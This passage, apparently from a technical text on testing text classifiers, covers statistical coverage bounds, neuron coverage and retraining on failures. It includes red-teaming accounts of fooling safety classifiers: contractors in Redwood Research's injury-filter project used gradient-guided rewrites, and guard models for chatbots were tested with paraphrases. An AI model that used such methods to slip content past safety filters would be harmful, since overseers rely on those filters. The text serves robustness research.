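A language model that writes or labels tests may make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested. Suppose reviewers start using an insult as praise, and both models label a sentence containing it as negative. SynthEval looks for disagreement between the models, so it would never show the sentence to a person. AutoTestForge would drop the sentence as too easy if the generator and all five voters made the same mistake.

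Some evidence suggests that tests favour the model that wrote them. *CodeBenchGen* (2024) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on programming problems. GPT-4 led by 6.6 percentage points on tests it had written, but by only 3.0 points on tests written by GPT-3.5.

AutoTestForge's results on text are mixed. When Xing and colleagues tested four large language models on sentiment, the failure rate averaged 35% with templates written by people and 20% with templates written by language models. They suggest that the generated templates are closer to what language models have seen in training. But the generated templates had the higher failure rate when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Wrong labels could have affected either result.

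The risk is probably greatest when the target is a language model from the same family as the generator. Developers can reduce it by using generators from different companies and by including some human-written templates. They can also have people label a random sample of the cases on which all the models agree, since the other checks would miss errors in those cases.

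## Measuring test coverage

A program can generate 10,000 test cases from a few templates, but the number of cases doesn't measure how much of the classifier's behavior they test. If all 10,000 are short complaints about flights, another 10,000 like them will add little. Coverage is how much a test set tests, and for text classifiers it can refer to the texts that users send, a list of categories that the developer has named, or the model's internal states.

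These meanings are easy to confuse. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) added spelling errors, stray characters and synonyms to four standard test sets to increase their coverage and make them more like real text. The new sets contain more kinds of error, but whether they are closer to real use depends on how often users make each kind. In one version, the program also corrupted the words that mattered most to the classifier, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

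### Coverage of the texts that users send

Suppose a developer draws n texts at random from those the classifier receives, and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

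For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. A classifier that fails on 0.3% of texts would classify 1,000 texts without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000), so a perfect result on 1,000 texts is still compatible with almost 3,000 errors per million. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 texts without a failure. Labelling them takes 750 hours if three judges each spend 30 seconds on every text. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

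Few classifiers label 1,000 texts without a mistake, so the rule is most useful for a single serious kind of error. Suppose the judges check 1,000 random messages and find no threat that the classifier labelled harmless. Missed threats then make up less than 0.3% of all messages. But if only 0.1% of messages are threats, the classifier could be missing every one of them. To estimate the share of threats it misses, the developer needs a random sample of threats. If the classifier catches all 300 threats in such a sample, that share is below 1%. Collecting 300 threats by random sampling would take about 300,000 messages because threats, like missed hate speech, are rare.

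The rule also applies to kinds of text that are missing from a sample. If 1,000 random reviews include none in a certain dialect, that dialect makes up less than 0.3% of reviews, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for one kind that the developer names in advance, not for all the missing kinds together. In the earlier example of 200 kinds of review that each account for one review in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 misses about 74 kinds, which together make up 7.4% of reviews.

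A developer who has sorted the sample into kinds can estimate this missing share by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of texts. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, about 74 of the 200 kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 74/1,000, or 7.4%.

### Samples that do not fit the rule

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that each text is an independent random draw from real use. Cases that a tester chose because they fail do not meet this condition. In Challenge.AI, for example, a third of the workers' attempts were confirmed failures, but the failure rate on ordinary sentences could be far lower.

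A perfect result on chosen cases doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate either. A thousand sentences from one negation template share most of their words, so a classifier that handles one of them will probably handle many of the others. Together they provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. A search for damaging typos that finds none also doesn't show how the classifier handles sarcasm.

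Even a random sample no longer gives a reliable limit on the failure rate once the developer has used it to make repairs. If 12 of 1,000 texts fail and the developer adjusts the classifier until all 1,000 pass, the 0.3% limit does not apply, because the repairs targeted the errors in that sample. The developer needs a new sample, and another when users start writing differently.

### Coverage of named categories

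A list of categories, such as the rows of CheckList's grid, makes sure that a test set includes rare kinds of text that a random sample would probably miss. The usual check is whether each category appears at least once. The four texts in this table pass it:

| Text | Negation | Dialect | Misspelling | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
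| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The categories here are hypothetical, but the pattern comes from *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), a NIST report on testing conventional software. Any two categories can combine in four ways (both, neither, or either one alone), so the six pairs of categories have 24 combinations. The four texts cover 19 of them.

No text combines negation with a misspelling, so the set can't show whether a classifier misreads "I dont like it". Dialect and misspellings always occur together, so if texts 2 and 4 both fail, the developer can't tell which one caused the failures. Two more texts would cover all five missing combinations: one with only negation and dialect, and one with only negation and a misspelling.

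The reported percentage depends on how coverage is defined. The test set covers 19 of the 24 combinations (79%), but only two of the six pairs of categories (33%) have all four combinations. By the first measure, even a test set with one text scores 25%, because that text covers one of the four combinations for every pair.

Large test suites have gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues describe a suite of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, although the suite was not designed to cover combinations.

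According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two conditions cause most failures in conventional software, and nearly all failures involve at most six. Testing every combination of up to six conditions is therefore almost as good as testing everything. Developers of text classifiers can't rely on this, because a combination such as "negation with a misspelling" describes an endless number of texts, while in conventional software a combination is often a precise set of input values. A classifier may classify "dont like" correctly but not "nto good", so developers need to test each combination on many texts and measure its failure rate separately.

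*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the same measure to machine learning and includes the model's outputs among the factors to combine. For a sentiment classifier, this means adding the correct label to the table. If every test with negation is a negative review, a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of criticism will pass them all. A positive review containing "not bad at all" could reveal the error.

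### Neuron coverage

The third meaning comes from an analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. A test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. But code coverage is almost useless for neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested.

They therefore counted neurons, the units of a network that each output a number. A test set covers a neuron if at least one input makes its output exceed a chosen threshold:

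neuron coverage = number of neurons above the threshold for at least one input / number of all neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons, and a neuron counts as covered when its output exceeds a threshold of 0.5. One text produces the outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The first text covers two neurons and the second adds one more, so coverage is 75%. In the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single input ran all the code but covered less than 10% of the neurons.

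Later measures are more detailed. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 1 and k is 10, outputs of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.71 reach two sections. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the training range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

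The analogy with code has limits. A neuron with an output of 0.49 still takes part in the calculation, and one that has reached 0.51 may cause errors in other texts. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) add in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that code coverage assumes that inputs that run the same code either all fail or all pass. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, because two nearly identical inputs can get different labels.

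### Coverage and errors in language models

Most research on neuron coverage has used image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Their classification results are for versions of BERT, T5 and Llama 2 with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models. They varied the measures' thresholds and numbers of sections to get 11 versions, which made 33 configurations across the three models.

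The researchers started with 5,000 correctly classified texts, then added 5,000 edited texts that the classifier got wrong. BERT's boundary coverage rose from 50% to about 70%, which seems to show that the measure responds to errors. But they also tried adding 5,000 texts with similar edits that had not changed the prediction. For the BERT-type models, the increases in percentage points were almost the same:

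| Measure | Edited texts, prediction unchanged | Edited texts, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 | 19.8 |

Ren and colleagues report that the erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. The paper also gives 0.28%, and the average from its results table is about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are far smaller than the 4.6 points that the noisy texts added on average, so coverage rose mainly because the texts were new rather than because the classifier got them wrong. The clearest exception was plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold in the Llama-type models, where the erroneous texts added 4.1 points and the noisy texts added 1.9.

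One reason may be that the researchers averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. If a neuron outputs 0.9 for one misspelled word and 0 for the other 99 words, its average is only 0.009, which hides the reaction to the misspelling. Measuring each token separately might detect more errors, but it would take more computation.

Using coverage to guide a search helped somewhat more. The program made random edits to 1,000 seed texts, and kept an edited text for further editing if it increased coverage. Each search produced 10,000 texts:

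| Guidance | Texts that changed the prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined guidance raised the yield from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match this table.) Plain neuron coverage added only 0.15 points. Random editing would need about 12,900 texts to produce the same 2,045 changed predictions. Without a time for the unguided search, we cannot tell which method is faster. Some of the changed predictions may also be false alarms.

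Searching directly for errors is probably better than letting coverage guide the search. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and confirmed that searches driven by coverage were less effective than those that used gradients.

### Coverage and diversity

Ren and colleagues got better results when they used coverage to compare how varied test sets were. They took 5,000 different texts, 5,000 near-copies made by lightly editing a small part of that set, and a larger set of near-copies. A good measure should score the different texts highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. Coverage gave this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, whereas random scores would give it in five or six. BERT's boundary coverage, for example, was 50% for the different texts, 42% for the larger set of near-copies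 and 32% for the smaller one.

They also compared 2,500 texts with one label, 5,000 texts with that same label, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two labels. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations.

These tests are easy because the sets differ so much, but low thresholds still caused some failures. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage was 100% for all three sets in the first test, so it could not distinguish them. A measure based on how neurons vary together was also unreliable, and one version's results depended on the order of the texts.

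Aghababaeyan and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with image models. In sets of natural images, coverage did not correlate with diversity or with the number of faults. They counted each group of similar errors as one fault to avoid counting the same cause repeatedly. The two studies may be compatible, because coverage might detect thousands of near-copies but miss the smaller differences between ordinary test sets.

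Coverage can be used to remove redundant tests. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) discarded tests from CheckList suites if they did not increase coverage. In one example, they kept "I liked the cabin crew" and dropped "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft". On average, they removed more than 60% of the tests.

The paper also reports that the failure rate among the remaining tests rose by 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa, but those figures use the best of ten thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over all ten, the rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Deleting tests at random would also leave the failure rate about the same on average. The filter makes a suite smaller, but to show that it keeps the most informative tests, the researchers would have to compare it with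 a random selection of the same size and count the distinct faults that each set finds.

### Measuring diversity without the classifier

A tester can also measure diversity from the inputs alone. Of the measures Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried, geometric diversity worked best. It uses a separate network to turn each input into a vector, then calculates the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, this is 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity, so it is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. In their image tests, geometric diversity was much better than neuron coverage at indicating which test sets would reveal more faults, and it took less time to compute.

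*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) found that choosing varied text inputs generally revealed more failures, though results differed considerably between tasks. On one collection of tasks, the best methods measured how similar texts were by compressing them together, since two similar texts compress to little more than the size of one. On the other, a method based on sentence vectors did best. Sentence vectors are less suitable for inputs such as strings of brackets, which have little meaning to represent.

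### What each measure allows a developer to say

| Evidence | A statement it supports |
|---|---|
| No failures in 1,000 random texts from June | "With 95% confidence, the classifier fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 texts like those it received in June." |
| 20 texts for every combination of two listed categories | "We tested each of these combinations, and these are the failure rates for the texts we used." |
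| Higher neuron coverage than another set of the same size | "This set produces a wider range of internal states in this classifier." |

The statement about neuron coverage is the weakest, because neuron coverage doesn't measure whether the classifier is right. But it doesn't require labels, so a developer can use it before paying anyone to read the texts. If 5,000 generated cases cover barely more neurons than the first 500, the generator is probably producing similar cases. Ren and colleagues also suggest using coverage to choose a balanced sample for labelling, although the classifier's predictions would already give a rough idea of the balance.

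Neuron coverage also has a possible advantage over measures based only on the texts. Two sentences may have similar vectors in a general-purpose network but produce very different neuron outputs in the target classifier, and only a measure with access to the classifier can detect that. Developers with white-box access therefore have a good reason to keep it as a measure of diversity. They should compare sets of the same size on the same classifier, with a threshold high enough that coverage stays well below 100%, and should not treat any percentage as a sign that they have tested enough. Customers who rent a classifier can't see its neurons, but they can measure how varied their test texts are.

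## Retraining on failing cases

Developers keep some valid failing cases as regression tests, a fixed set of texts on which they check every new version of the classifier. They add others, with their correct labels, to the training data for the next version. The same text can't serve both purposes, because a classifier may memorize the labels of texts it was trained on.

### Splitting failures by seed and by kind

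Even if the training and test sets share no texts, a classifier can pass the tests without being fixed when both sets come from the same seeds. Suppose a search program makes five failing versions of each of 40 seed texts. The developer shuffles the 200 cases, trains on 160 and tests on the other 40. One test case, labelled "positive", is "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb". The training set almost certainly contains another version of this sentence, since the chance that all four other versions are also in the test set is about 0.1%. The classifier can learn that any text starting with "The plot is thin but" is positive, and learn nothing about "superb". With shortcuts like this, it might pass 39 of the 40 tests, and the repair would look complete.

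The developer can prevent this leak by assigning whole seeds, 32 to training and eight to testing. The retrained classifier may then pass only 28 of the 40 tests, but that score is a better estimate of how it handles the same kinds of edit in new sentences. To find out whether the repair helps with other kinds of edit, the developer also has to keep one kind out of training, for example by training on misspellings and synonyms and testing on inserted phrases.

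*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) trained BERT on some kinds of behavioural test case and tested it on others. Scores on the kinds used in training were too optimistic, because gains there could come with losses elsewhere. Improvements did carry over between closely related kinds. For example, after training on personal pronouns and on "former" and "latter", BERT could handle possessive pronouns without training on them. Training on test cases alone also made BERT worse at its general task, but mixing in ordinary texts reduced this loss.

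A regression set should include texts that the old version classified correctly, because retraining can introduce new errors. After one AdaTest repair, for instance, the classifier mislabelled "I oppose the Muslim ban". If the developer uses the set to choose the best of ten retrained versions, that version's score on the set will be somewhat too high, so the final score should come from texts that weren't used to choose it.

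### A classifier for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable a classifier can become when it is repeatedly retrained on its failures. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless substitute, they used a language model that continues fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier that blocks any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. They wanted to stop the classifier from letting any injury through.

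The first classifier was a relative of BERT, trained on 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of them with injuries. The researchers then collected failures in three rounds and retrained after each:

1. Contractors wrote excerpts by hand and could submit any that they considered injurious and the classifier gave less than a 5% probability of injury. This added 1,492 training texts.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and a program kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless. This added 12,514 texts.
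3. Contractors rewrote injurious excerpts with a special tool, which added 4,904 texts.

The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked a word, the tool listed replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. It could also suggest insertions. This is much like CLARE's search, except that a person picks the edits and can reject those that remove the injury from the text.

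Other people labelled all the submissions and found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training texts and 62% of the rewrites. The new texts replaced randomly chosen ordinary ones, so every version of the classifier trained on the same number of texts.

The main result is the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure:

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
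| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find each failure. In eight hours with the tool, a contractor would still find about 18 failures in the final classifier, compared with 37 in the first.

Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 new excerpts, and one of the versions in between missed three. These are too few misses to tell whether the error rate on ordinary stories had also halved.

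Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The system blocked any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, so it rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This matters little for a story generator, because it can try again, and readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a moderation system that removed a quarter of harmless posts would be unusable.

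### The failures that remained

The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be less blatant than those they found in the first. In one excerpt that fooled the first classifier, a character has plainly lost a hand, whereas one that fooled the final classifier only implies that a girl's father has died, by having her see him in the afterlife. This comparison is based on one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier. The excerpts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as well, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

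A bug in the project also put 15 rewrites of validation texts into the training set. The researchers noticed this only after training. Fixing the bug did not change which settings they would have chosen, and the test set was unaffected.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the team's first announcement was too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a team member had found an excerpt in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier also labelled more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless, although people had found injuries in most of them. So retraining had pushed some scores above a threshold of 0.2% without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries.

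The team offered several explanations. The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-made examples. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, which led them to borderline cases, and many reused the same tricks. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once during the last round, so it had little chance to learn to counter those tricks. They also suspected that it had learned to recognise signs of the rewriting rather than injuries. The doubled search times are as consistent with this as with a real improvement.

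### Training on targeted paraphrases

Paraphrasing whole sentences can produce more varied failures than editing single words. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a language model to write paraphrases that a classifier gets wrong. For each paraphrase the model received

reward = ½ × (1 − probability of the true label) + ½ × mutual implication

Mutual implication measures how strongly the original and the paraphrase imply each other, averaged over the two directions. If a paraphrase preserves the meaning well (a mutual implication score of 0.9) and lowers the true label's probability to 0.2, the reward is 0.85. If it reverses the meaning (0.1) and lowers the probability to 0, the reward is 0.55.

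Kassem and Saad discarded paraphrases with a mutual implication score below 0.5, added the rest to the training data and retrained five classifiers related to BERT. Average accuracy on new paraphrases of this kind rose from 37.7% to 45.4%. Accuracy on ordinary test texts rose in 19 of 23 comparisons, by half a percentage point on average. Paraphrases aimed at one classifier usually helped the others too, raising accuracy on ordinary film reviews in 14 of 17 cases.

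The retrained classifiers' predictions still didn't match the labels for more than half of the paraphrases, but some of those labels were probably mistaken. Human judges found that only 72% of a sample of 36 paraphrases had kept the original sentiment. If that rate holds for the whole test, a perfect classifier would score about 72%.

In the same experiments, Kassem and Saad retrained the classifiers on texts from a program that rewrites sentences in other styles. Accuracy on these rewritten texts rose by 21 points, much more than with their own method. But judges found that the original label still fit only about a third of a small sample of them, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell in 21 of 22 comparisons. The classifiers had apparently learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

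### Training for consistent verdicts

Pairs of equivalent texts can be useful even when the correct label is unknown. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studies guard models, which are classifiers that check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

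Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase each answer. They then calculated one target score for each group of paraphrases and trained the guard model to move all the scores in the group towards it. Because this training uses no labels, the model learns which score is right only from the target. If five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.95, their mean is 0.44, well above most of the scores. Training towards the mean made verdicts very consistent but pushed the guard models towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. When a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, Pinneri and Louizos therefore use the 25th percentile, which is 0.21 in this example. They use the 75th percentile in the opposite case and the 40th if the scores are balanced.

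They measured the flip rate, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. Averaged over three confidence bands and six guard models, it fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on a separate set of labelled answers rose for five of the six models, by 1.6 percentage points on average across all six. (The "2.5%" in the abstract is a relative increase.)

Much of the improvement carried over to styles that were not in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk, where the average flip rate fell from 50% to 37%. But four of the 18 individual rates rose. Three of those were for answers that the guard models had classified as safe with high confidence. Such answers seem to make up the large majority.

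Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the original. One example in the paper pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second would still let authorised people in. The same small model wrote and checked the paraphrases. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were ones that people had rated as very similar, although a stricter cut-off raised this to 92%.

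A classifier's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. The larger version of the guard model ShieldGemma cut its flip rate from 30% to 16%, but its accuracy on the labelled answers was still only 49%.

### Synthetic texts for weak classes

A classifier may fail on a class because it has seen few examples of it. In *AUTOGETS*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a company's system that sorts 39,100 support messages into 15 classes. The smallest class, T13, had 180 messages, and the classifier found just a third of the T13 messages in the test data.

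The program gives GPT-3.5 a few real messages from the weak class and asks for similar ones. It then retrains the classifier with the new texts, measures the result, and tries other examples. The best version raised recall for T13 by a third, from 0.33 to 0.44, but this was apparently a gain of only five messages. All the relative changes in recall for T13 are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the original classifier found 15 of 45 test messages and the best version found 20.

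Texts from GPT-3.5 usually helped more than random small edits to existing messages. On a public set of questions, they raised recall for the rarest class by up to 39%, compared with 26% for the random edits.

The overall score hardly changed in the support-message experiments, but scores for individual classes did. In one series, the researchers targeted each class in turn, and recall for class T15 fell whenever they targeted another class, apparently by between one and five of the 53 messages that the classifier had originally found. The new texts may have led the classifier to assign T15 messages to other classes. Alternatively, the original recall may have been high by chance, so that any retraining would have lowered it. Retraining a few times without new texts would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who watched only the overall score would miss the losses.

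### Proving that no substitution changes the label

Retraining can only use failures that someone has found or generated. Certification is instead an attempt to prove that no substitution from a stated list can change a text's label. A 20-word text with eight listed substitutes per word has about 12 quintillion versions, too many to query, but a program can calculate a limit on how far any of them could move the classifier's score.

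Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, list up to eight nearby words in an embedding space for each word. Because words enter the network as vectors, replacing one changes some of the input numbers by known amounts, written δ. The researchers give this limit:

change in score ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

M_j is an upper limit on how steeply the score can change with input j, anywhere in the permitted range. T_jk is an upper limit on the curvature, which is how fast that slope can change as input k changes. A program calculates both from the network's weights and the permitted range of inputs. During training, a penalty on M and T encourages smooth responses.

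Suppose the "positive" score leads by 1.2 and two input numbers can each change by up to 0.5. If the lead's slopes are at most 1.0 and 0.6, the first sum is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If all four curvature limits are 0.4, the second part is ½ × 4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. The lead can shrink by at most 1.0, so the label must stay positive. If the lead were 0.7, the calculation could not guarantee the label, even if no listed substitution changed it.

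As written, the curvature term makes the limit looser. If the slopes never exceed 1.0 and 0.6, the first sum alone limits the change in score to 0.8. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, is based on that simpler limit. Curvature would help if the first sum used the slopes at the original text instead of the steepest slopes anywhere. If those slopes were 0.6 and 0.3, the limit would be 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. Since the published proof is no stronger than the simpler one, any advantage of the published method must come from the smoother training.

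Bouri and colleagues tested the classifiers with several search programs, including PWWS and particle swarm:

| Network and texts | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, film reviews | Standard | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| | Slope penalty | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| | Slope and curvature | 88.4% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Convolutional, question topics | Standard | 72.6% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
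| | Slope penalty | 72.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| | Slope and curvature | 63.3% | 88.6% | 90.7% |

The abstract calls the gains "certified robust accuracy", but the figures measure how often the searches failed, which does not prove robustness. They also cover only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. For the convolutional network, 90.7% of those texts is about 57% of all texts (0.907 × 0.633), and its ordinary accuracy fell by more than nine points. The figures for the other defences never exceed ordinary accuracy, so they may have been calculated over all texts. If so, the slope penalty alone would do better on the convolutional network, with 67% against 57%.

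Even a real proof would cover only substitutions from the list, not other synonyms, misspellings, insertions or deletions. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a classifier with a guarantee against word replacement did worse than an ordinary one when a program inserted phrases. The method also works only for recurrent and convolutional networks, not BERT or large language models.

A proof that the label stays the same doesn't show that the label is right. If the classifier mislabels the original text, the proof guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every listed version. The list can also contain opposites, such as "fast" and "slow", so a classifier might be certified because it ignores the difference between them.

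### When the classifier learns only the edit

Retraining on failing cases helps most with other failures that have a similar cause. SP-Defense trains on single-word changes, which usually also helped against programs that replace several words. But training on the first round of hate-speech texts did not improve results on the texts from rounds 3 and 4. The German hate-speech project found that more varied training texts also help.

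A classifier can also pass the tests by treating the edit itself as evidence for a label. Suppose a spam filter misses messages with digits in place of letters, such as "netw0rk cust0mer", and the developer adds 500 of them to the training data. All 500 are spam, so the filter can learn that a digit inside a word means spam. Splitting by seed won't reveal this, because every held-out case is also spam and the filter will catch nearly all of them.

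The developer can check whether the retrained filter is reacting to the edits themselves by making the same edits to legitimate messages. If the filter flagged 1% of these before retraining and flags 30% afterwards, it has learned to flag the edits rather than recognize the words behind them. Training on edited messages of both kinds, in similar numbers, removes this shortcut. The developer should then run the search again on the new version with fresh seeds, because the old failures were chosen to fool the previous version.
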